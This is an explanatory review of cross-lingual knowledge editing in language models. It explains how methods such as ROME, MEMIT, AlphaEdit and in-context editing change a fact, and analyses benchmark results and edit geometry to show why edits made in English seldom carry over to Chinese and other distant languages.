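# Cross-lingual knowledge editing: does a fact changed in one language change in the others?

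## How a fact is edited, and what it means for the edit to carry over

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a trained language model without retraining it. Language models learn facts from their training text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. Retraining a large model to correct one of them is too expensive. Most early research edited and tested a model in the same language, such as English. But people use the same models in many languages, and a correction made in one language may not carry over to the others.

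For example, an editor might alter a model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" so that it completes it with "Paris" instead. (Tests often use false facts because the model is unlikely to have picked them up in training.) Someone then asks the altered model in Chinese, 太空针塔在哪座城市? ("In which city is the Space Needle?"). If it answers 巴黎 (Paris), the edit has carried over. If it answers 西雅图 (Seattle), the model now gives English and Chinese readers different answers. English is the *edit language* in this example, and Chinese is the *query language*. *Carry-over* means that the edited fact appears in a query language that was not used in the edit.

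### The MLP layer as a memory

*Weight edits* change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The best-known methods for making them are based on a view of how a transformer, the network design behind most language models, recalls facts. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), which processes each token's vector separately. The MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters.

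An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies that by a second matrix. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed reading the two matrices as a memory. Each row of the first matrix is a key, which responds to some pattern in the text so far. The matching row of the second is a value, which makes certain next words more likely. The layer's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly its key responded.

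To test this, they drew 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, found the 25 passages that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, another to phrases ending in a range of times. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word of a key's value matched the next word of the key's top passage in up to 3.5% of cases, far above chance (0.0004%) but still low. In the lower layers, the match was close to zero. A typical input activated hundreds of memories in each layer, and in at least roughly 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single memory. So the layer does not keep each fact in a separate memory. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents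 key-value memory as one interpretation of the layer.

### ROME, step by step

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduces an editing method based on this view, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and uses the Space Needle as its example.

To decide which part of the model to edit, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual prompts, added noise to the subject's name, and then restored internal states to see which ones brought back the right answer. Middle-layer states at the last token of the subject's name did so strongly. At that token, the MLPs contributed 6.6 percentage points to the probability of the right answer, compared with 1.6 for attention. ROME therefore changes a single MLP in the middle of the network and targets the change at that token.

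ROME also simplifies the picture of the memory. It treats the whole vector in the middle of the MLP as one key, k, rather than the thousands of small keys per layer that Geva and colleagues described, and it treats the output of the second matrix, W, as one value, v. Looking up a fact is then the multiplication Wk = v. The key identifies the subject to the layer, and the value leads to the answer. An edit takes three steps.

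1. **Compute the key.** Run the model on texts that end with "Space Needle", each opening with a different short random string, and read off the vector in the middle of the chosen MLP at the name's last token. The average over these texts is k.
2. **Find a value.** Search, by gradient descent, for a vector v that makes "Paris" likely when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A second term in the search holds the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the Space Needle remains a tower. No parameter changes in this step.
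3. **Insert the pair.** Change W by a matrix ΔW, so that the layer returns v when it receives k.

Many matrices would do for the last step. ROME picks the one that disturbs the layer's existing contents least, in the sense of least squares, and that choice has an exact solution:

ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here r = v − Wk is the *residual*, the value the edit needs minus the value the layer currently returns, and kᵀ is k written as a row. C, whose inverse is C⁻¹, is the average of qqᵀ over the keys q that the layer produces on a large sample of Wikipedia text. It shows which directions existing keys occupy most heavily. Multiplying ΔW by k cancels the fraction and leaves r, so the new matrix returns Wk + r, which equals v.

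A toy case with two-dimensional keys shows what C does. If existing keys lie mostly along the first axis, C might have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For k = (1, 1), the row kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k) is then (0.2, 0.8). The key k receives the full residual, since 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. A key along the first axis, (1, 0), receives a fifth of it, and a key along the second, (0, 1), receives four fifths. Without C, both would receive half. C therefore shifts the edit's side effects toward directions with fewer existing keys. The update is "rank-one" because it is a single column times a single row, so for any key it can only move the output along r, by an amount that depends on the key.

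This works well within English. On GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that edited models preferred the new answer to the old one for nearly all of the exact prompts and for 96.4% of rephrased ones. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the models still preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. However, each edit works in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

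If reversing a sentence can make the edit fail, translating it might too. When the edit language is English, k comes from the English name, v from an English prompt and an English answer, and C usually from English text. The procedure normally uses no Chinese, so any carry-over to Chinese has to come from the way the model already relates the two languages.

### Other ways to edit

ROME writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to thousands at once with MEMIT, which spreads the change over several MLPs and uses a least-squares compromise between the new facts and the old ones. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer for 96.7% of the exact prompts, compared with 21.0% after ROME was applied 10,000 times in a row.

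*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects existing knowledge more strictly by projecting the update onto the null space of the existing keys, meaning the directions those keys leave unused. The projected change gives zero when multiplied by an existing key, so the layer's output for that key stays the same. In practice the guarantee is approximate, because the method estimates the existing keys from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts and treats nearly unused directions as unused.

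The obvious alternative is fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on the new fact until the model produces it. In the GPT-2 XL tests, fine-tuning always produced the new fact on the exact prompts but left only 40.4% of the similar subjects intact. Limiting how much each parameter can change raised that to 70.3%, but the model then failed on most rephrased prompts.

An *in-context edit* states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it lasts only as long as that text stays in the prompt. The standard method is IKE, from Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* It places the new fact and up to 32 worked examples before the question. The examples are of three kinds. "Copy" examples repeat a new fact, "update" examples apply one to a rephrased question, and "retain" examples show an unrelated question keeping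 its old answer. If the new fact is that Joe Biden is president of the US, the edit should change the answer to "Who is the president of the US?" but not the answer about the president of Russia. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds its prompts from the same three kinds of example.

### Defining success across languages

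*Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to pose the cross-lingual editing task. It used mBERT, an older multilingual model that fills in missing words rather than writing free text. Its definition requires the same output for every translation of the edited input. This suits a model that chooses among fixed labels, but works less well when the answer also has to be translated.

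Wang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, restated the task for models that generate text. Let p be the original model and p′ the edited one. The edit consists of a question x and a new answer y, both in the edit language. X is the edit's scope, the set of all questions in that language that mean the same as x, and T translates into the query language. A perfect edit meets two conditions:

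- For a question q in the edit language, p′(q) = y if q belongs to X, and p′(q) = p(q) otherwise.
- For a question q in the query language, p′(q) = T(y) if q belongs to T(X), and p′(q) = p(q) otherwise.

The definition requires every translated version of the question to get the translated answer, and every other answer to stay the same. Both requirements are strict. A model that answers the Chinese question with "Paris" in Latin letters fails the first, because its answer is not T(y), even though the edit has clearly affected that answer.

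No test can check every question, so Wang and colleagues sample four kinds and score each separately. For the Space Needle edit they might look like this:

| Measure | Example question | Answer wanted after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The exact question used for the edit | Paris |
| Generality | "Where would I go to see the Space Needle?", or the same question in Chinese | Paris, or 巴黎 |
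| Locality | "In which city is the Brooklyn Bridge?" | Whatever the model answered before |
| Portability | "Which river runs through the city where the Space Needle stands?" | The Seine |

Reliability applies only to the edit language. Wang and colleagues measure generality, locality and portability in both languages, and generality in the query language is the most direct measure of whether an edit carries over. (Papers that use "efficacy" and "specificity" mean roughly reliability and locality.) Portability does not quite fit the formal definition. The question about the river does not mean the same as the question about the city, so under the definition its answer should not change. Portability is included because a model that has learned the new fact, rather than just memorised a string of words, should be able to reason from it.

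An edit's measured success also depends on how the test scores answers. *Exact match* gives credit only when the answer is identical to the reference. *F1* gives partial credit for shared tokens. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's tokens that occur in the reference and the share of the reference's tokens that occur in the answer. Suppose the reference is "University of Paris" and each word counts as one token. "Paris University" has the right meaning but scores 0 on exact match and 0.8 on F1. "University of Leeds" is wrong and also scores 0 on exact match, but it scores 0.67 on F1 because two of its three words match the reference.

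F1 can therefore be well above zero even when nothing has carried over. If the test uses true facts, a model may also give the "new" answer before it is edited. GPT-J, for example, got 26.4% of the 10,000 facts in the MEMIT test right before any editing. A model's *unedited score* is its score on a metric before editing, and only the part of a result above that score counts as carry-over.

### One store or many

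Whether to expect an English edit to reach Chinese depends on how the model stores the fact. At one extreme, the model has a single internal store for all its languages, and English and Chinese questions are different routes to the same entry. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement an interlingua. At the other extreme, the model has learned the fact separately in each language and keeps a copy for each.

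Prompting an unedited model does little to distinguish the two pictures. Its training text very likely gave the fact in both languages, so it outputs Seattle in English and 西雅图 in Chinese under either one. A weight edit distinguishes them because it inserts an answer that was supplied in only one language.

If a model stores each fact once for all languages, a Chinese question should behave like another paraphrase of the English one. Generality should then be about as high in Chinese as in English, and German should have no advantage over Chinese despite being closer to English. If the model stores a separate copy for each language, the Chinese answer should stay at Seattle and the Chinese score at its unedited level, and correcting the fact everywhere should take one edit per language. Real models may well lie between the two, since Xu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that multilingual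 models contain both language-specific parameters and parameters common to all languages.

If a weight edit carries over strongly, it is hard to argue that the model stores a separate copy of the fact for each language. Failure to carry over is less informative, because the model may store separate copies, or a single copy that the edit changed in a way that doesn't affect its answers to Chinese questions. Verma and colleagues also caution that the layer these methods edit may not be the layer where the model stores the fact. In-context edits provide less evidence about storage whether or not they carry over, because they leave the stored fact unchanged and test whether the model can read a sentence in one language and use it in another.

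## What the tests found

Weight edits made in English rarely change a model's answer to the same question in Chinese, though they carry over somewhat more often to German or French. In-context edits carry over far more often but also tend to change answers to unrelated questions.

### English and Chinese

Wang and colleagues ran the first tests on models that generate text. They translated part of ZsRE, an English question-answering dataset already used in editing research, into Chinese. The resulting dataset, Bi-ZsRE, has 10,000 training items, 3,000 validation items and 1,037 test items. GPT-3.5 translated the training and validation items, and GPT-4 translated the test items. Three native Chinese speakers then checked the test translations and corrected about 6% of them.

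They compared seven editing methods: fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT, IKE and three others. SERAC stores edits outside the model and uses a classifier to decide when a question concerns one of them. MEND trains a helper network that turns a fine-tuning gradient into a weight edit. KN looks for the individual MLP units that hold a fact and changes those. The four models all had about 7 billion parameters. Two were versions of Meta's LLaMA with extra training in Chinese, and two were Baichuan models, which support both languages. (SERAC and MEND ran only on the LLaMA versions.)

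Take Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B, edited in English with ROME. The edited model gave exactly the new answer to 97.20% of the questions used for the edits and to 87.85% of rephrased English questions. For Chinese questions the figure was 6.75%, or 70 questions out of 1,037. With IKE it was 69.72%. The other models show the same pattern (exact match after English edits, in %):

| Model | ROME, English | ROME, Chinese | MEMIT, English | MEMIT, Chinese | IKE, English | IKE, Chinese |
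|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B | 87.85 | 6.75 | 81.97 | 6.75 | 98.36 | 69.72 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 55.06 | 3.28 | 61.43 | 3.95 | 99.32 | 77.72 |
| Baichuan-7B | 42.53 | 1.45 | 49.66 | 2.51 | 99.61 | 98.65 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 59.88 | 7.52 | 73.19 | 11.09 | 70.30 | 95.85 |

Edits made in Chinese carried over to English no better. After Chinese edits with ROME, Baichuan2-7B gave the new answer to 83.70% of rephrased Chinese questions and 1.06% of English ones.

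IKE's success came with poor locality. On Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B, only 36.26% of answers to unrelated English questions and 6.75% of answers to unrelated Chinese questions stayed exactly the same, compared with 81.49% and 67.60% for ROME.

Wang and colleagues also concluded that editing itself works better in English, perhaps because the models know English better. For ROME on Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B, reliability F1 was 98.98 for English edits and 36.63 for Chinese ones. But the Chinese edits scored 81.83 on rephrased Chinese questions, and it would be strange for a model to do so much worse on the exact question used for the edit than on a paraphrase of it. Every method except IKE shows the same pattern on every model; MEMIT, for example, scored 35.54 and 81.11. The reliability scores for Chinese edits look more like the scores on English questions, so one possibility is that the reliability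 test for these edits mistakenly used English questions instead of Chinese ones.

Later results suggest that the answer depends on the model. In *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) also tested ROME in English and Chinese. On the chat version of Llama 2, reliability F1 was 96.09 for English edits and 72.24 for Chinese ones. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has stronger multilingual abilities, it was 99.48 for English and 99.36 for Chinese.

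### What an unedited model would score

Most of Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B's F1 score on Chinese questions after English edits with ROME probably has nothing to do with the edit. The score is 26.65, which is more encouraging than the low exact-match scores above for the same answers. But fine-tuning and MEND score 22.08 and 17.08 F1 in Chinese even though they hardly edited this model, with exact match of 0.77% and 2.22% on the edited questions themselves.

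The F1 scores for portability are even more misleading. Fine-tuning scores higher than ROME on the Chinese reasoning questions (24.63 against 17.07), although neither method answered any of them exactly right. This may be partly because Chinese answers in the test set are longer, averaging 4.69 tokens against 3.11 for English, which leaves more room for partial matches.

The simplest check is to score the model before editing it. Wang, Haddow and Birch (2023), in *Retrieval-augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing*, did this for 12 languages. They translated the ZsRE test questions into ten languages with Google Translate, took the Chinese from Bi-ZsRE, and removed duplicates, which left 743 items. The resulting dataset, MzsRE, uses false facts. These are some of their exact-match results for Llama 2 with ROME, in %:

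| Other language | Unedited, asked in that language | Edited in English, asked in that language | Edited in that language, asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.54 | 16.02 | 37.55 |
| Spanish | 0.13 | 12.25 | 32.84 |
| Czech | 0.13 | 10.77 | 16.96 |
| Vietnamese | 0.13 | 4.31 | 4.85 |
| Turkish | 0.54 | 1.21 | 3.90 |
| Chinese | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| Russian | 0.40 | 0.13 | 1.35 |
| Thai | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

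(The unedited score in English was 1.08%.)

Edits made in English clearly carry over to German to some extent, but not to Chinese, where the edited model does exactly as well as the unedited one. At least for the European languages, edits carry over more often into English than out of it. A German edit reaches English more than twice as often as an English edit reaches German.

The same tests confirm the problem with F1. SERAC never produced an exact answer in any of the 11 other languages, but its F1 reached 19.91 in Russian, slightly above ROME's 18.10.

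Bi-ZsRE uses the same source questions, so unedited models probably get around 1% exact match on it too. If so, a few of ROME's edits carried over to the other language in Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B, where it scored 6.75%, but possibly none did in Baichuan-7B, where it scored 1.45%.

Translated datasets also cover mostly people and places that matter to English speakers, and the translations can sound unnatural. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) therefore started from Chinese in *CLM-Bench*. They used the model DeepSeek-R1 to draft false facts, with English versions, in 24 domains, the largest being Chinese literature. Human reviewers then removed duplicates and errors, which left 1,010 facts. One sample entry changes the main economic form of medieval Europe from the manorial economy to industrial manufacturing.

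Hu and colleagues inserted 1,000 facts at a time with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, another method that edits many facts at once. They scored answers by the share of tokens the model predicted correctly, which gives partial credit as F1 does. These are the results for Llama3-8B, in %:

| Method | Edit language | Chinese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Chinese | 63.21 | 19.55 |
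| MEMIT | English | 44.42 | 75.47 |
| PMET | Chinese | 41.83 | 19.50 |
| PMET | English | 43.15 | 19.60 |

MEMIT edits seem to have almost no effect across languages, whether from English to Chinese or from Chinese to English. English edits score much higher when tested in Chinese than Chinese edits do when tested in English, but PMET gets almost the same two scores whichever language the edit is in. PMET seems to have had no effect on the edited facts, in which case both methods' scores are roughly those of the unedited model.

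This is an inference, since Hu and colleagues don't report scores from before editing. PMET did change the model, because some answers to unrelated questions changed. But other results support the inference. MEMIT's scores in the other language stayed at about 43% for Chinese and 19–21% for English when it inserted 10 or 100 facts instead of 1,000, and were 44.32% and 19.64% when it edited higher layers. Real carry-over would probably vary more. On a Llama 2 model with extra Chinese training, MEMIT's scores in the other language (39.79% and 30.27%) are again close to PMET's.

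Some of the other combinations damaged the model too badly to measure carry-over. After 1,000 Chinese edits with AlphaEdit, for instance, Llama3-8B scored 1.85% on the Chinese questions used for the edits.

### Closer and more distant languages

Carry-over also depends on how close the two languages are, even when neither is English. Beniwal, D and Singh (2024), in *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models*, made edits in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Gujarati and Bengali. In their fact-checking task, the model labels a statement as supported or refuted. Each edit flips the label for one statement, and the researchers then check whether the label also flips for a paraphrase in another language. They used 1,193 edits on three fairly small models.

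After MEND edits in English to the middle layers of mBERT, the model gave the new label for 94.13% of French paraphrases, 75.44% of Hindi ones and 62.95% of Gujarati ones. After edits in Hindi, the rates were 86.50% in Gujarati and 87.76% in Bengali, but only 59.85% in English. So the six languages fall into two groups, and edits carry over strongly within each group but more weakly between them.

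The choice of layers also matters. When MEND edited the first layers instead, English edits still scored 87.51% in French but only 58.93% in Hindi and 52.56% in Gujarati. With two labels, random guessing would score about 50%, so the Gujarati result may reflect no carry-over at all. This is uncertain, because a model that consistently kept its old label would score well below 50%.

Verma and colleagues found a similar ordering on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. Their questions came from BMIKE-53, a multilingual benchmark for in-context editing that Nie and colleagues published in 2025. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the original one, even if the model would not output it. For false facts edited in English with AlphaEdit, the success rate was 96.99% in English, 89.61% in German, 58.74% in Hindi, 57.86% in Chinese and 54.08% in Urdu.

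Those last three figures are much higher than the exact-match results for distant languages, but interpreting them also depends on the unedited model's score. A model that ranked the two answers at random would score about 50%, while one that had learned the true answer should score far lower before the edit. MEMIT, which worked poorly in this test even in English, scored 5.15% in English and 0.87% in Chinese. If the unedited model's score is anywhere near that level, AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the old one for about half of the facts in Chinese. An edit might therefore make the new answer more likely in another language without making it the model's first choice, an effect that exact match would miss.

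In *Cross-Lingual Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing*, Khandelwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) built a multilingual benchmark of questions that require combining several facts. They found that editing methods did significantly worse across languages than within English. Verma and colleagues cite another multilingual benchmark, MLaKE, as showing a similar gap.

### Putting the new fact in the prompt

In-context edits avoid much of this problem, though not equally in every language. IKE's edits carried over well on the Bi-ZsRE models, all of which had substantial training in Chinese. Wang, Haddow and Birch found that on the original Llama 2, English edits with IKE produced the exact answer for 51.49% of German questions, but only 6.36% of Chinese and 3.18% of Thai ones.

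ReMaKE, a method tested by its own developers, keeps the new facts in a separate database. A multilingual classifier searches it for a fact that matches each question. If it finds one, ReMaKE adds the fact to the prompt, along with 16 worked examples in both languages. Otherwise, the question goes to the model unchanged. After edits in English, exact-match accuracy rose to 81.70% in German, 54.78% in Chinese and 32.44% in Thai.

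The bilingual examples made a large difference in Chinese, where ReMaKE scored 25.44% with no examples, 17.63% with examples only in English and 54.78% with examples in both languages. So part of IKE's failure in Chinese probably comes from the form of the prompt rather than from an inability to use an English fact. Reasoning from the new fact was still difficult. With bilingual examples, ReMaKE correctly answered 31.49% of the portability questions in English but only 5.92% in Chinese, where the unedited model scored 1.08%.

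Wu and colleagues instead trained the model to use facts from the prompt. Their method, X-KDE, first fine-tunes the model on English and Chinese examples in which the new fact and the question may be in different languages. A second round of training rewards answers in the language of the question. After that, each new fact is supplied in the prompt, without further changes to the model's parameters.

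On MzsRE, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and English edits, the average F1 over the 11 other languages was 56.55 for ROME, 76.18 for IKE and 86.74 for X-KDE. The averages in the paper are 60.13, 77.99 and 87.72 because they include English. Fine-tuning a single layer on the answer alone scored 66.05 over the 11 languages, higher than ROME, which also edits the model's weights.

Wu and colleagues do not report unedited F1 for each language, but Llama 2's unedited score in Thai was probably about 36. ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning all scored between 35.44 and 36.46 in Thai, even though their English scores ranged from 52.92 to 99.96. IKE scored much higher in Thai, at 54.38, and X-KDE scored 89.66, although its training data contained no Thai.

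F1 scores are also hard to compare between papers. For facts edited in English with ROME and tested in Chinese, Wang, Haddow and Birch report an F1 of 11.18 on Llama 2, while Wu and colleagues report 49.94 on the chat version of Llama 2.

It remains difficult to keep in-context edits from affecting unrelated questions. With ReMaKE, at least 93% of unrelated answers on MzsRE stayed the same in every language, but MzsRE has only one unrelated question per fact, and it is usually easy to tell apart from the edit. In *CLICKER*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a harder test in five languages, with ten unrelated questions per fact that all ask about the same kind of thing as the edit. For example, if the edit changes the official language of the United Nations to Indonesian, one of the unrelated questions asks for the official language of South Africa.

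On this test, with English edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ReMaKE kept only 12.75% of unrelated answers the same, and IKE kept 22.84%. CLICKER, the method Jiang and colleagues propose, kept 99.79%. It trains its search step on near misses of this kind to return nothing when no stored fact fits, and adds a final step that puts the answer into the question's language. CLICKER also gave the new answer to 84.50% of translated questions, slightly more than ReMaKE's 82.00%. On GPT-4o-mini, whose parameters users cannot edit, CLICKER gave the new answer to 94.50% and kept 99.33% of unrelated answers the same.

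## Why an edit to the weights misses the other language

An English edit made with ROME or a related method tends not to carry over to Chinese, for two reasons. The subject's Chinese name produces a different key, so the edited layer applies only a small part of the change. That change also points mostly in a different direction from the one a Chinese edit would have produced. Both effects are clear in measurements of the model's internals, but it is less clear how well they predict its answers.

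### Comparing the edits themselves

Hu and colleagues compared the matrices that MEMIT adds to Llama3-8B when it inserts the same facts in Chinese and in English. They treated each matrix as one long vector and computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was between 0.027 and 0.042 for batches of 1 to 1,000 facts. When they inserted the facts in both languages at once, the added matrix was almost exactly the sum of the Chinese and English matrices (cosine similarity above 0.976).

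They conclude that the model keeps its Chinese and English knowledge in separate subspaces. However, they have no same-language control, such as the similarity between edits made with two English phrasings of the same fact. They also measured only one layer, which they chose because it separated the two languages most strongly.

The control matters because two edits can have a very low cosine similarity even when their parts overlap. A single-fact edit is a column (the residual) times a row (computed from the key), so the cosine similarity of two edits is the similarity of their columns times the similarity of their rows. If these are 0.3 and 0.1, the edits have a similarity of only 0.03. The near-perfect sum is not strong evidence either, because MEMIT's formula produces one whenever two sets of keys overlap little. Two sets of unrelated English facts might well give the same result.

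### What an English edit delivers to a Chinese question

Verma and colleagues measure the two parts separately. Let k₁ and r₁ be the key and residual for a fact in English, and k₂ and r₂ the ones ROME would compute for the same fact in Chinese. The English edit adds r₁k₁ᵀC⁻¹ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁) to the matrix W. A Chinese question gives the layer k₂ instead of k₁, so the layer returns

Wk₂ + αr₁, where α = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

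The number α measures how much the two keys overlap, with more weight on directions that few existing keys use. Identical keys give α = 1. In the toy case from the first section, where the edited key was (1, 1), a Chinese key of (1, 0) would give α = 0.2, and the Chinese question would receive a fifth of the English change.

A Chinese edit would have added r₂, so the English edit misses by r₂ − αr₁. Part of r₂ may lie along r₁, and the rest is perpendicular to it: r₂ = γr₁ + r₂⊥. By Pythagoras, the squared gap relative to the length of r₁ is

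‖r₂ − αr₁‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r₂⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

The first term disappears when α equals γ, that is, when the English edit supplies the right amount of r₁. The second term doesn't depend on α. It comes from the part of the needed change that points in a different direction from r₁, so no amount of r₁ can supply it. AlphaEdit's projection doesn't help, because it changes how the layer responds to keys but not the direction of the residuals.

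With ROME at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, the German averages are α = 0.212 and γ = 0.470, and the perpendicular part averages 0.913 times the length of r₁. The gap is then √((0.470 − 0.212)² + 0.913²), or about 0.95. Without any edit (α = 0) it would be 1.03, so the English edit closes less than a tenth of it. The best possible overlap, α = 0.470, would lower the gap only to 0.913. Identical keys (α = 1) would overshoot and raise it to 1.06.

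The same calculation for the other languages gives the last two columns of this table. Those columns are only illustrative, because the formula applies to single facts rather than to averages.

| Query language | α | γ | Perpendicular part | Gap without the edit | Gap after an English edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.470 | 0.913 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.297 | 0.966 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
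| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.231 | 0.901 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.197 | 0.882 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Verma and colleagues' main finding is that the perpendicular part accounts for most of the gap in every language. But this part is about the same size in all four languages, and slightly larger in German than in Urdu, so it can't explain why edits reach German more often. The differences in α and γ are a more likely explanation.

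On the same model, AlphaEdit's success rate was about 90% in German but below 60% in Hindi, Chinese and Urdu, which roughly fits that explanation. But the edits probably contributed very little to the rates in the three distant languages. Verma and colleagues also measured how much each edit shifted the odds of the new answer against the old one. On average, English edits multiplied those odds by about 2,600 in English and 100 in German, but only by 1.3 in Hindi and 1.2 in Urdu and Chinese. When AlphaEdit changed layers 20–24 instead, the Chinese odds moved by less than 1% on average, and the success rate was still 51.17%.

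The distant languages can be edited directly. ROME edits made in Hindi, Urdu or Chinese multiplied the odds in that language by 1.6 to 3.1, while English edits slightly lowered the odds in all three.

Inserting many facts at once can also cause a Chinese question about one fact to trigger changes meant for others. When MEMIT inserted 50 facts at a time, the combined strength of these unintended effects was 8 to 20 times that of the intended ones in Hindi and Urdu, and 4 to 5 times in German.

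### Is the mismatch really about language?

The mismatch could come from editing the wrong layer. To test this, Verma and colleagues took 82 facts and, for each fact and language, picked whichever of seven layers gave the smallest perpendicular part. This isn't possible in practice because it requires knowing r₂ in advance. Even so, the average perpendicular part fell only from 0.86–0.93 to 0.77–0.80.

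Another possibility is that r₂ differs from r₁ in a regular way, so that a formula could convert one into the other. Of three kinds of predictor trained to estimate r₂ from r₁, the best explained 3.6% of the variation in r₂ for German and 0.8% for Urdu at layer 20. This seems low given that γ is 0.470 for German. One explanation is that much of the overlap is common to all facts, which the share of variation explained doesn't count. The result also doesn't rule out better estimates from predictors that use the keys or the wording of the question as well as r₁.

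In the most informative check, Verma and colleagues included the kind of control that Hu and colleagues lacked. For 21 facts, they compared the residual for the original English sentence with the residuals for an English paraphrase, an inverted English sentence ("Y is the capital of X" becomes "The capital of X is Y") and four translations. The angles in the table follow from the averages in the other two columns.

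| Compared with the original English sentence | γ | Perpendicular part | Angle between residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.556 | 0.718 | 52° |
| German translation | 0.591 | 0.826 | 54° |
| Inverted English sentence | 0.522 | 0.829 | 58° |
| Chinese translation | 0.400 | 1.031 | 69° |
| Hindi translation | 0.229 | 0.941 | 76° |
| Urdu translation | 0.190 | 0.920 | 78° |

Most of the perpendicular part is present even when the language stays the same. It is already 0.718 for an English paraphrase, although ROME's edits usually work on English paraphrases. One likely reason is that many different values would make the model answer "Paris", and the search finds only one of them. If so, the residual r₂ is only one of the many changes that would work in Chinese, and an edit can miss it and still produce the right answer.

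Edits often carry over to German translations but usually not to inverted English sentences, yet the perpendicular part is about the same for both. It is therefore a poor guide by itself to whether an edit will carry over.

Language still has an effect. Across Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, the perpendicular part was larger than for the English paraphrase by 0.246 on average (95% confidence interval 0.177 to 0.322). The angles follow the same pattern, with German's close to the paraphrase's and those of the other three languages much larger. Chinese has the largest perpendicular part partly because its residuals are longer, but by angle it is closer to English than Hindi and Urdu are.

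### From the gap to the answer

Facts with a larger gap carry over slightly less well, as expected if the gap explains failed carry-over. Verma and colleagues measured how much more a native edit raised the probability of the right answer than an English edit did. The rank correlation between this difference and the gap (Spearman's, where 1 would be a perfect match) was 0.22 for German, 0.20 for Urdu, 0.12 for Hindi and 0.11 for Chinese. The researchers describe the gap as a useful diagnostic across many facts rather than a prediction for each one.

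ROME's results suggest that an edit's success is only loosely connected to the gap between the language of the edit and the language of the question. That gap is zero when both are in English, yet on false facts ROME succeeded in only 50.78% of cases in English, compared with 72.62% in German. If an edit barely works in the language it was made in, its failure in Chinese may have little to do with the change of language.

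The evidence also comes from only two models, and their results don't fully agree. Gemma-3-4B has the same large perpendicular part and even less key overlap. But AlphaEdit's English edits to Gemma strongly shifted the odds for false facts in every language, and they shifted the odds in Hindi more than Hindi edits did (8.6 against 5.7, on a logarithmic scale). With facts from zsRE, the same method failed to shift the odds towards the new answer even in English. These results may reflect general damage to the model rather than carry-over, but they don't fit the simple explanation that mismatched residuals block the edit.

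### Making the keys more alike

One way to test this explanation is to change the geometry and see whether carry-over improves. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned layers 16–25 on parallel zsRE facts with a contrastive objective, which trains the model to give the same subject similar internal vectors in two languages and to give different subjects different vectors. They then repeated the ROME edits on the other dataset. The gaps in this table again come from applying the formula to the averages.

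| Query language | α, before → after | Gap, before → after | Success in %, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 → 0.858 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 72.62 → 61.17 |
| Hindi | 0.025 → 0.618 | 0.92 → 1.02 | 49.61 → 50.19 |
| Urdu | 0.015 → 0.517 | 0.90 → 0.99 | 46.70 → 59.22 |
| Chinese | 0.086 → 0.579 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 33.59 → 39.51 |

The training greatly increased the key overlap, but success rose clearly only in Urdu and Chinese, and it fell in German. Verma and colleagues take this to mean that key overlap is necessary but not sufficient, because the perpendicular part remains.

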